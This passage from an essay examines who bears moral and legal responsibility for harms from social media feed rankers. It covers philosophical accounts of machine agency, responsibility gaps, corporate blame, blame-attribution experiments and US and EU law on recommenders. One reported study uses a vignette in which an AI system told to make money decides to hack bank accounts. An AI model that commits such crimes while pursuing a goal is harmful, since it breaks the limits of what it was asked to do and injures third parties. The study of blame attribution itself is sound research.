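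Peter-Paul Verbeek puts more emphasis on how technology changes its users. He calls technological artefacts "active mediators" that help shape what people perceive and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see through the order of their results. Social media feeds do this too. A man who sees his neighbour's complaint about a cycle lane at the top of his feed, above a reply box, may come to see the neighbour as an opponent in an argument. For Verbeek, moral agency belongs to people and technology in combination, not to the ranker alone.

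This describes the influence of a feed well, but it can make the man and the ranker look more equal than they are. The man can later regret his reply and apologise. Engineers can change the ranker after he complains, but it can't feel regret or apologise. One can accept that the feed helped to shape his act without attributing any of the agency to it.

Mark Coeckelbergh wants to include artificial agents in moral discussion without lowering the threshold for moral agency as far as Floridi and Sanders do. He proposes asking how a system appears to the people who deal with it, and he calls the agency and responsibility they attribute to it "virtual". For example, a video maker might believe that the algorithm is punishing her for taking a holiday and start posting daily to win back its favour. Her belief affects what she does whether or not the algorithm can punish anyone.

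Appearances are therefore worth studying, but they can mislead. Véliz quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who warned that some words for machines act as "linguistic Trojan horses" because they bring in other human concepts unnoticed. If the video maker thinks of the ranker as a judge she has offended, she may not ask who at the company decided to reward daily posting.

Floridi avoided some of this confusion in 2025, when he argued that AI is best understood as agency without intelligence, because it can act successfully without understanding what it does. This description fits a feed ranker well. It conflicts with Cristianini's view that recommenders are intelligent, but mainly because the two mean different things by intelligence. An agent that understands nothing has no grasp of moral reasons, so fitting Floridi's description doesn't make a ranker a moral agent in the sense Véliz and Semler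 use.

### The six systems under each account

In the table, the column for Floridi and Sanders assumes an observer who watches a system for months without seeing its code. Johnson, Véliz and Semler share a column because their accounts lead to the same answer, though for different reasons.

| System | Floridi and Sanders: moral agent? | Johnson, Véliz and Semler: moral agent? | Moor's class | Brey's moral factor and Verbeek's mediator? | Coeckelbergh's virtual agent? |
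|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | No | No | Ethical impact | Yes | Unlikely |
| List of banned words | No, unless staff's changes look like learning | No | Implicit | Yes | Possibly |
| Database of illegal images | No, with the same exception | No | Implicit | Yes | Unlikely |
| Hate-speech classifier | Yes, if staff retrain it on its mistakes | No | Implicit | Yes | Possibly |
| Trained engagement ranker | Yes | No | Ethical impact, partly implicit | Yes | Often |
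| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Ethical impact, or implicit if its reward penalises harm | Yes | Often |

Each "yes" in the column for Floridi and Sanders depends on two contested premises: that the right level of abstraction hides the code, and that a moral agent need only be a source of good or evil. At the level of the full code, every "yes" becomes a "no".

The other three accounts all conclude that these systems are not moral agents, and that conclusion is more secure because the accounts don't all depend on the same disputed claim. Johnson's argument depends on the premise that intending to act requires a freedom computers lack, and Véliz's on the premise that moral understanding requires feeling. Semler's conditions depend on neither premise, and the six systems still don't meet them because the systems have no moral concepts and don't respond to moral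 reasons. All three accounts do assume that moral agency takes more than causing good or harm, which Floridi and Sanders reject.

The dispute about feeling would matter more if a platform replaced its weighted sum with a language model that read each post, considered who might be hurt and decided where to rank it. Such a model could be a moral agent on Semler's account if it handled unfamiliar cases well and changed its decisions for good moral reasons, but Johnson's and Véliz's accounts would still exclude it.

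## If the algorithm is not to blame, who is?

If a feed ranker is not a moral agent, any blame for the harm it causes must fall on people or on the company that runs it. Philosophers usually require that a person had control, meaning a real choice between courses of action, and knew the relevant facts before they can be blamed. Most also blame people for some harm they cause through ignorance, if they should have found out the facts. A driver who never checks her brakes can't excuse a crash by saying she didn't know they were worn.

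### The responsibility gap

With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who meets these conditions. Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the operator learns from the manual what a machine will do, and that this passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

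Matthias argues that machines that learn while in use no longer fit this pattern. In one example, a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. Such systems learn by trial and error, so nobody can remove all the errors without removing the learning. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which the machines do some harm that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for.

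A ranker that engineers retrain every day resembles the lifts, because its makers can't predict that it will show a particular insult to a particular cyclist on Tuesday. A common reply is that there is no responsibility gap, since somebody chose to release an unpredictable system. Matthias partly agrees in a footnote. He says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as separate from the missed meeting. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) go further and argue that people can fairly blame a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They are less sure about blaming the car's developers, who have less say in that decision.

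The strength of this reply depends on what the blame is for. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't rule out any one of them failing. That is a fair point about a single missed meeting, but the most serious complaints about feeds concern rates. Suppose an experiment shows that a new reply weight raises hostile posts from 6% to 9% of views, on a platform with a billion views a day. The company can't identify any of the 30 million extra daily hostile views in advance, but it knows they will happen. Few people would excuse a factory owner for releasing a poison that will kill one neighbour in 10,000 just because he doesn't know which neighbour will die.

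The gap is therefore real but narrower than Matthias suggests. It covers harms that no reasonable test would have revealed, and some feeds will cause such harms. *Who do we blame for the filter bubble?* points out that interactions between code, data and users make it hard to predict the effects of a change.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that such gaps exist but don't think they are new or always a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers should not be the only people who decide what is reasonable. Courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to define medical negligence, partly because a profession may protect its own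 interests. Feeds don't yet have an agreed standard of care, so it is hard to say when a platform has taken enough precautions.

### Many hands

Blame can also be hard to assign when no machine learning is involved. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to say who is responsible for it, though he did not conclude that nobody was.

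Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996 and returned to it as a co-author of *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). The paper follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a person is to blame for a harm if their action was faulty and caused it. When many people build a system, it becomes unclear who caused a harm. Developers who describe errors as unavoidable "bugs" also make it unclear whether anyone acted wrongly. The other two barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identifies are the habit of blaming the computer and terms of service that let companies own software without accepting liability for it.

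Suppose five teams at a platform each make a change that raises views of hostile posts by 1%, and the company reviews only changes that raise them by more than 2%. Together the changes raise hostile views by about 5.1% (1.01⁵ ≈ 1.051), but no team broke the rule. Questioning the teams one at a time may reveal nobody who did anything seriously wrong. The main fault lies in a review process that didn't account for the total, and the people who designed it may have left years ago.

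### Four gaps and their remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four kinds. The table gives a social media example of each, with remedies based on their proposals.

| Gap | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody meets the conditions for blame | A ranker has a harmful effect that no reasonable test would have found | Give someone enough knowledge and authority to prevent harm |
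| Moral accountability: people can't explain their actions to each other | An engineer can't tell an author why her posts stopped reaching people | Systems and procedures that staff understand |
| Public accountability: officials can't explain decisions to the public | An election authority relies on a filter whose workings a company keeps secret | Officials who understand the filter and must answer for it |
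| Active responsibility: people don't recognise or carry out their duty to prevent harm | A manager sincerely believes that abuse is another department's concern | Training, incentives and a different professional culture |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A fund that compensates victims without proof of fault wouldn't explain what happened or make managers more careful. A ranker that engineers can explain would help with accountability, but explaining an outcome afterwards doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it. Blame doesn't always require an explanation, since an executive can be at fault for knowingly using a system that nobody understands.

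Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour an approach called meaningful human control. It requires, among other things, that at least one person understands what a system can and can't do, accepts responsibility for its behaviour, and can act on that responsibility. A platform could name such a person before it changes a ranking weight, but that person would need the power to reverse the change to be more than a scapegoat.

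### Can a company be to blame?

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can be a moral agent in its own right. A company has roles that determine who decides what, and rules that determine when a decision counts as the company's. An executive who follows those rules when approving how much weight a ranking algorithm gives replies may be acting on the company's reasons, such as a growth target, even if she would have chosen differently herself.

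Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the related view in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces choices between right and wrong, can understand what is at stake and get evidence about it, and controls which option it takes. A platform that runs experiments, discusses the results and sets its own ranking weights appears to meet all three conditions. List and Pettit also warn that if only individuals could be responsible, people could organise themselves so that a group does harm and nobody is responsible for it.

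Manuel Velasquez rejects this view in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do*. He argues that a company can act only through its members, so responsibility belongs to the members who brought the act about. Punishing the company can also hurt innocent employees and shareholders. The five teams are a difficult case for him because the wrong seems larger than any member's fault. He could answer that current managers should have noticed the weak review rule. That may often be true, but people can still blame both the managers and the company.

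If a company is an agent, its ranker may be part of that agent, much as its accounting rules are. The ranker doesn't respond to moral reasons by itself, but the company does when it changes a weight because of a report about threats. On this view, a company can't excuse itself by blaming the algorithm, which was carrying out the company's policy. The excuse has more force for effects that the company didn't choose and couldn't have detected, but the company is to blame if it knows its ranker is likely to cause harm and keeps running it unchanged.

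### One harm and six candidates

Suppose a platform raises the weight of a reply from 2 to 10 in January to encourage conversation. In March, staff warn that hostile posts have risen from 6% to 9% of views in an experiment. They recommend a weight of 5, which would remove most of the increase and reduce time spent on the platform by 1%. An executive keeps the weight at 10. In June, the feed spreads hostile posts about a councillor who supported a cycle lane. She receives hundreds of threats and resigns.

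In January, the company could have foreseen the rise in hostility, even if nobody there did, because Facebook's 2018 change had already led to similar warnings. From March, the company did foresee it. Nobody could have known that this councillor would become a target, but people can normally be blamed for a risk without knowing who will be harmed.

Helping to cause a harm is no reason to blame a platform if the harm was unforeseeable. Suppose a post about a new footbridge gets so many replies that the ranker shows it to half the city, and the bridge collapses under the visitors because of a hidden crack. The weight the ranker gives to replies helped to cause the collapse, but the platform could not have foreseen it.

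**The engineer** who set the weight knew in January that it would favour posts that get replies. She could have asked for a test of what kind of replies they got, so she may be at fault for not asking. After March she knew about the harm but couldn't overrule the executive. If she was one of the people who warned him, she had done much of what her position allowed. She could still have refused to work on the feed, though another engineer would probably have replaced her.

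**The executive** is the easiest person to blame, since he had read the warning and could have changed the weight in a day. His best defence is that every ranking has drawbacks. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts. Users saw 27% less toxic content, but use of the platform fell by 35%. If the executive's only alternative had led to a loss that large, he would have a serious argument, at least if many people valued the service. But he had an alternative that would have reduced use by 1%. He would be less to blame if the warning had been vague, or if he had good reason to distrust the experiment.

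**The company** had the same information as the executive and more ways to act on it. It could change the weight, who hears warnings, and what earns a bonus. If executives' pay depends on how long users spend in the app, another executive would probably have made the same choice, so blaming only this one would leave a cause of the harm in place. The company can also compensate the councillor and apologise to her.

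**The users** who threatened her are responsible for their threats, whatever the feed showed them. Others replied to defend her and unintentionally helped the hostile posts spread. Most of them couldn't have known this unless the platform had published its weights, and no single reply made much difference. Some evidence supports holding users more responsible for what they see. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) found that what people watch on YouTube has mostly reflected their own preferences, at least since its algorithm changed in 2019. In Kalra's experiment, people with random feeds shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts, which suggests that the appetite for such posts doesn't depend entirely on ranking. But none of this makes the councillor responsible for what happened to her, because she suffered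 from other people's preferences.

**The advertisers** paid for the attention that the hostile posts attracted. They probably knew that feeds can promote angry posts but didn't know about the March experiment. A small shop would have changed nothing by pulling its ads, but several large companies might have changed the executive's mind if they had pulled theirs together. If a newspaper had published the warning in April, the advertisers who stayed would have had a weaker excuse.

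**The regulator** could learn about the experiment only if the law let it demand the company's records or if someone leaked them. A regulator that had that power and never used it shares some of the blame, but if it lacked the power, the fault may lie with the legislature. Regulators can also make later harms easier to foresee. After accidents with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, the US Food and Drug Administration changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*.

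Many people are responsible in this case, so their number need not create a responsibility gap. Their shares of blame also don't have to add up to 100%. If two people push a car off a cliff together, neither is half as guilty because the other helped. The executive can't reduce his blame by pointing out that the users were cruel.

### Moral outsourcing

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team when the company published its audit of political reach in 2021, uses the term "moral outsourcing" for this way of avoiding blame. People speak of an AI system as if it made its own choices, and so pass their moral decisions on to it. The headline "the algorithm drove a councillor from office" would be an example, because it leaves out the executive and the March warning. Nissenbaum made much the same complaint about people using the computer as a scapegoat.

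Someone could reply that refusing to describe algorithms as acting also hides the fact that sometimes no person made the choice. Nobody at the platform decided to promote posts about the councillor. The ranker selected them because of patterns it had learned. The company might even use the absence of a responsible person to claim that nothing went wrong. In some cases no individual decides on the ranker's general behaviour either, as when routine testing selects a feed that makes people dependent on it.

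Both sides have a point, because describing what a system does is different from deciding who should answer for it. People can say both that the ranker learned to favour insults and that the company kept using it after an experiment had shown this. The first statement helps engineers find the cause, and the second identifies who could have prevented the harm. Chowdhury's charge applies when people leave out the second.

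### Do people blame companies less when an algorithm decides?

Moral outsourcing would matter less if the public still held companies responsible for what their algorithms do. The closest evidence comes from experiments on hiring. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) had people read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its initial screening, done by either a human specialist or an algorithm, gave them low ratings. In one experiment, 225 men rated how liable the company was for intentional discrimination, from 0 to 100. The average was 66.6 when a person had screened the applicants and 49.1 when an algorithm had.

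However, the question was about intentional discrimination, and a biased algorithm may well be weaker evidence of intent than a biased employee. The participants might have been just as willing to hold the company liable for negligence.

Another of the experiments measured outrage at the company before and after people learned of the discrimination. Outrage rose from 11.4 to 60.2 with a human screener, and from 23.6 to 64.5 with an algorithm. Discrimination by the algorithm added less outrage, but people had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, and the final levels did not differ significantly between the human and the algorithm.

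Outrage also depended on who had made the algorithm. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 5.85 when a man had discriminated, 5.83 when the algorithm came from a firm known for treating women badly, and 4.96 when the firm was known for treating women well. This suggests that telling people about the makers can restore outrage an algorithm would otherwise reduce, although participants may simply have disliked the sexist firm.

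Other findings conflict with these. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that when a task turns out badly, observers may be more lenient towards people who delegated it to a machine than towards those who delegated it to another person. The delegators in that experiment did not exploit this leniency, but companies might.

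People seem to receive more blame when they work with an AI system than when they work with another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with about 1,800 participants, on mistakes and discrimination in bank lending. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI, even when they had to imagine themselves as that human. They saw the AI as less autonomous than a human teammate, which helps to explain the result. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance.

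Advice from an AI system shifts little blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to act selfishly. They held an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one, with average scores of 35.7 and 37.8. The source of the advice did not affect how much they punished the person who followed it.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a basic story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it decides to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the system an average blame rating of 78 out of 100 and the user 45. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story in one experiment, ratings of the user fell but ratings of the AI hardly changed, and participants saw the developer as a major cause.

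Participants judged a developer who had ignored a known danger about as harshly as one who had skipped the safety tests. They may therefore treat foreseeable harm much like foreseen harm. If so, a platform that avoids testing its feed so that it can later say it didn't know would not escape much blame. The comparison is imperfect because the user had asked for the hacking in the first story but not in the second.

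None of these experiments was about a social media feed. A more direct test would give people different versions of the councillor's story. In one, they would read that the algorithm promoted the hostile posts. In another, they would read that the company kept a formula that promoted them after its staff had warned against it. A third version with both details could show whether naming the algorithm reduces blame even when people know the company was warned.

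## Whom does the law hold to account for what a feed promotes?

The United States, the European Union, China and Australia all hold companies to account for their feeds, and none treats the algorithm as liable. An algorithm owns nothing, so it could not pay damages or a fine. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced autonomous robots "electronic persons" with legal duties, but the Commission never proposed it.

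Executives are harder to hold liable in court than to blame morally. In November 2024 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, dismissed claims that Mark Zuckerberg was personally liable for harm to young users. Controlling a company doesn't by itself make someone liable for what it does, and the plaintiffs had shown too little about Zuckerberg's own part. An executive who had read a warning and overruled it, like the executive in the councillor example, might be easier to hold liable.

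### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 to let online services moderate content without becoming liable for everything they missed. A year earlier, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under that reasoning, a service would have been safer if it removed nothing.

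Under the statute, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If the complaint about the cycle lane falsely accused a councillor of taking bribes, the councillor could sue the woman who wrote it but not the platform. A service remains liable for information it helped to create. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a housing site lost its protection for making every user answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children. The court contrasted these questions with "neutral tools", which users can use for good or bad purposes.

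Recommendations are hard to classify, because the platform writes none of the posts but decides who sees them. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook even if its software had recommended posts by Hamas. The court reasoned that arranging and distributing other people's material is what publishers do.

### A neutral tool or the company's own speech?

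When an injured person sues, a platform usually argues that its feed is a neutral tool for other people's speech, but it argues that the feed is its own expression, protected by the First Amendment, when a state tries to dictate what the feed shows.

The Supreme Court accepted something like the neutral-tool description in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for Islamic State had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding terrorism. They argued, among other things, that the companies' algorithms had recommended the group's posts. The justices unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not knowingly given the attack substantial help. The Court said the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", since they matched any post with whoever was likely to view it. The ruling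 concerned anti-terrorism law, and in a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

A year later the Court described feeds very differently. Texas had barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had restricted how they could moderate candidates and news organisations. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless explained for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to select and order posts in a feed like Facebook's. She wrote that a state may not interfere just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

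Kagan left open the question of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, "without any regard to independent content standards". Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether any person makes an expressive choice when a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model determines which posts qualify.

X's published formula shows how hard it would be to draw this line. The probabilities come from users' behaviour, but people at X chose the weights and the adjustments for strangers and mutual follows. Those choices are value judgements, but none depends on what a post says, so they may not be "content standards". A ranker could therefore have values built into it, in the sense philosophers debate, without being expressive in Kagan's sense. X's labels for reply bait and its moderation filters do depend on what posts say. Most large feeds have both kinds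 of rule, so a feed that responds only to behaviour may be rare.

### Two appeals courts disagree

In December 2021 Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. Her mother sued. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reasoned roughly as follows:

1. According to *Moody*, a platform's selection of posts can be its own expression.
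2. TikTok's algorithm selected this video for Nylah, who had not searched for it.
3. The recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech.
4. Section 230 protects a service only from claims about information that others provided.
5. So Section 230 did not block a claim about the recommendation.

The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The plaintiff was a daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of the nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. She argued that Facebook's design had helped to radicalise Roof. The court compared ranking posts by engagement to an editor's decision about where to print an article, and held that Section 230 protected the ranking. It also found that she had not adequately connected Facebook's conduct to the murders. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

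The weak point in *Anderson* is the move from the third step to the fifth. When a newspaper editor chooses a reader's letter to print, the words are still the reader's. Publishers make such choices in almost everything they do. If those choices turned the selected material into the platform's own speech, Section 230 would protect little more than storage, and companies would again have a reason not to moderate. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) takes this side.

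The Third Circuit was right, however, that a complaint about a platform's choice to recommend a video differs from a complaint about the video's content. Nylah's mother objected that TikTok had sent a dangerous video to a child, and she could accept that adults might lawfully watch it. But getting past Section 230 only allowed her case to continue. She would still have to prove that TikTok was at fault and that the fault caused her daughter's death.

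The two defences don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can publish other people's words and also express something by choosing which ones to promote. In 2025 a New York appeals court accepted both in lawsuits over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. It reasoned that Section 230 protects recommendations if recommending counts as publishing, and the First Amendment protects them if they are the platform's own speech, so the platforms are protected in either case. According to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026), Meta relied on both defences in August 2026, when it asked the Supreme Court to stop a case in which Nevada accuses it of designing its services to addict young people.

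A company contradicts itself if it tells one court that its ranker ranks posts without regard to their content and another that the same ranker applies the company's editorial judgement. Evidence about the ranker's formula, training and filters could settle which description is true.

### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs have increasingly avoided this dispute by suing over features instead of posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit allowed the suit because Snap could have designed the filter differently without monitoring anyone's posts. Lawyers now make the same argument about infinite scrolling, notifications and personalised feeds. The argument is weaker for feeds because a feed affects no one until it contains posts.

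In March 2026, in the first big trial over social media addiction, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million (Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*). Meta then argued that Section 230 should have protected it because the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's content, not to its platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge let the verdict stand (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*).

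In March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties, the maximum of $5,000 for each of about 75,000 violations. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund, most of it for treating young people. In *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, the blogger rawveg (2026) quotes the judge's finding that Meta's platforms were "a cause of and substantial contributing factor to" the state's youth mental health crisis. Biedscheid rejected the Section 230 defence because the state had challenged design features rather than users' posts.

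However, he did not order Meta to change the design or use of its algorithms. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that he thought such an order could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta must still improve how it identifies children under 13. It is a little odd that Meta must pay for harm its design helped to cause but may keep its ranking system. Damages can still pressure a company to change its formula, but the company chooses the new one. Meta said it would appeal.

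On 10 August the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued, which makes such cases harder to stop early. *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits* (Mion, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 lawsuits against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat can proceed. Masnick and Beadon (2026) object that the main benefit of Section 230 was to end bad cases early. That matters most to small services, which may settle a weak claim because they can't afford to fight it. But early dismissal also keeps internal documents out of court. If a company's staff had warned that the weight its feed gave to replies was increasing hostility, plaintiffs might never learn of it unless their case lasted long enough for a judge to order disclosure.

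### Meta's settlement with the states

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to federal trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the danger. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states without admitting wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal after questioning lawyers about its details. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

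Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that $12 billion of the $17.1 billion settlement is guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. Meta must limit teenagers' use at night, hide like counts from them by default and let them switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data.

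The ranked feed remains the default for teenagers. Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal relies too much on parents and does not address default algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. Jeff Allen, who found Twitter's ranking weights in 2023, welcomed the audits but expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential, which would leave researchers and parents unable to check whether the changes worked.

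*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports a different worry, that some of the terms would be unconstitutional if a legislature or court had imposed them. A company can agree to limits on its own speech, but a state that threatens an enormous penalty can strongly influence what it agrees to. Meta said in a court filing that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that legal experts thought such a sum unlikely, if not impossible.

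California has tried legislation as well. SB 976 requires a parent's consent before a platform can show a child a personalised feed, and limits children to an hour a day of such feeds by default. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose refused to suspend the law while companies challenge it. Masnick (2026), a critic of the ruling, says it protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend speech. If higher courts agree, filtering algorithms will have more constitutional protection than ranking algorithms, although both select what people see.

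### When another user commits the crime

In May 2022 Payton Gendron murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online, and in his diary he called himself an internet "addict". Survivors and relatives of the victims sued the companies whose platforms he had used, arguing that the platforms' addictive design had helped radicalise him.

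New York's highest court dismissed the lawsuits on 23 November 2026 by four votes to three (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). The claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit failed because of causation, not Section 230. To win damages, a plaintiff must show that the harm was a natural and foreseeable result of what the defendant did. The majority thought Gendron's crime was so extraordinary that it broke the causal chain between the platforms' design and the deaths.

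Goldman (2026) points out in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that the majority opinion has only six paragraphs and that one judge, Caitlin Halligan, decided the outcome. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly accused the companies of designing addictive products. But she sided with the companies because the design had allegedly harmed the shooter, Gendron, who then planned the murders carefully. She also worried that liability would have almost no limit if it could rest on a correlation between using social media and a type of crime. The majority limited its ruling to cases in which the addictive features harmed someone other than the plaintiff, so the ruling doesn't prevent addicted users from suing.

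Halligan's worry points to a difference between law and ethics. People can reasonably blame a company for increasing the rate of some harm even if it can't predict the victims, but someone suing for damages normally has to connect the company's conduct to a particular injury. The councillor who resigned after threats from strangers would probably struggle to do this. New Mexico's task was easier because it sued over the mental health of young people in general, for which statistics are better evidence. A state may therefore be a more effective plaintiff than any of the victims when a feed slightly raises a risk for millions of people.

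### The European Union's duties on the system

European law also protects platforms from much of the liability for users' posts. A company that hosts posts is not liable for illegal ones it doesn't know about, provided it acts promptly once it learns of them. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2021 case about YouTube that recommending videos automatically does not by itself give a company such knowledge.

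The Digital Services Act keeps this protection and adds duties concerning the system as a whole. The strictest apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- Every online platform that uses a recommender must explain its main parameters in plain language, including the most important criteria and why they matter more than others.
- Very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's behaviour or characteristics.
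- They must assess systemic risks every year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce them.
- They must give approved researchers data for studying such risks, and must also give researchers access to data that is already public.

The listed risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic debate, public health and children. A platform has to consider how its recommender contributes to each risk, and an independent auditor checks the platform's work. The Commission can demand internal data and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, roughly the same as the guaranteed part of its American settlement.

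In the EU, these powers would let the Commission demand the results of the March experiment in the councillor's case without waiting for a leak. If the company had ignored a serious risk, the Commission could fine it even if none of the hostile posts was illegal, but the councillor would not receive any of the money.

The transparency rule requires a company to describe its criteria but not to publish their weights. In August 2026, X disclosed more than the rule requires. The rule on profiling doesn't require a chronological feed or change the default. TikTok, for example, responded with a feed of videos popular in the user's area and around the world.

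In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make it easy for Facebook and Instagram users to find feeds that don't use profiling, and to remember the user's choice. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps hid these feeds and returned users to the ranked one when they reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal.

Access to platforms' unpublished data could help outsiders answer questions they have not been able to. Ibrahim and colleagues could not rule out watch time as the cause of TikTok's Republican tilt, because only TikTok had the watch-time data. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for such data through national regulators if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU.

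The table lists the Commission's main steps against the three companies up to February 2026.

| Company | Subject | Step |
|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising database and obstacles for researchers | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 |
| X | Risks from its recommender, including a switch to one based on Grok | Wider investigation, January 2026 |
| TikTok | Rewards for watching videos in TikTok Lite | Binding promise to withdraw them, August 2024 |
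| TikTok | Risks to elections from its recommender, after Romania's annulled presidential vote | Investigation, December 2024 |
| TikTok | Its advertising database | Binding promise to improve it, December 2025 |
| TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scrolling and a highly personalised feed | Preliminary finding of a breach, February 2026 |
| Meta | Demotion of political content, and effects on children | Investigations, April and May 2024 |
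| Meta and TikTok | Obstacles for researchers who want public data | Preliminary findings of a breach, October 2025 |

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer, not a final decision. The steps that led to a fine or a binding promise concerned databases, labels, researchers' access and a rewards scheme. The Commission did not decide in any of them which posts a main feed should favour. Its case against TikTok's design comes closer to a judgement about ranking, because making the feed hold people's attention for less time would mean ranking posts with a different aim.

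New EU rules on defective products may give European victims another way to claim damages. From 9 December 2026, the rules will cover software and medically recognised psychological injury. The rules do not treat information as a product, so courts may have to separate a feed's design from its posts, much as American courts do.

### China's "mainstream values"

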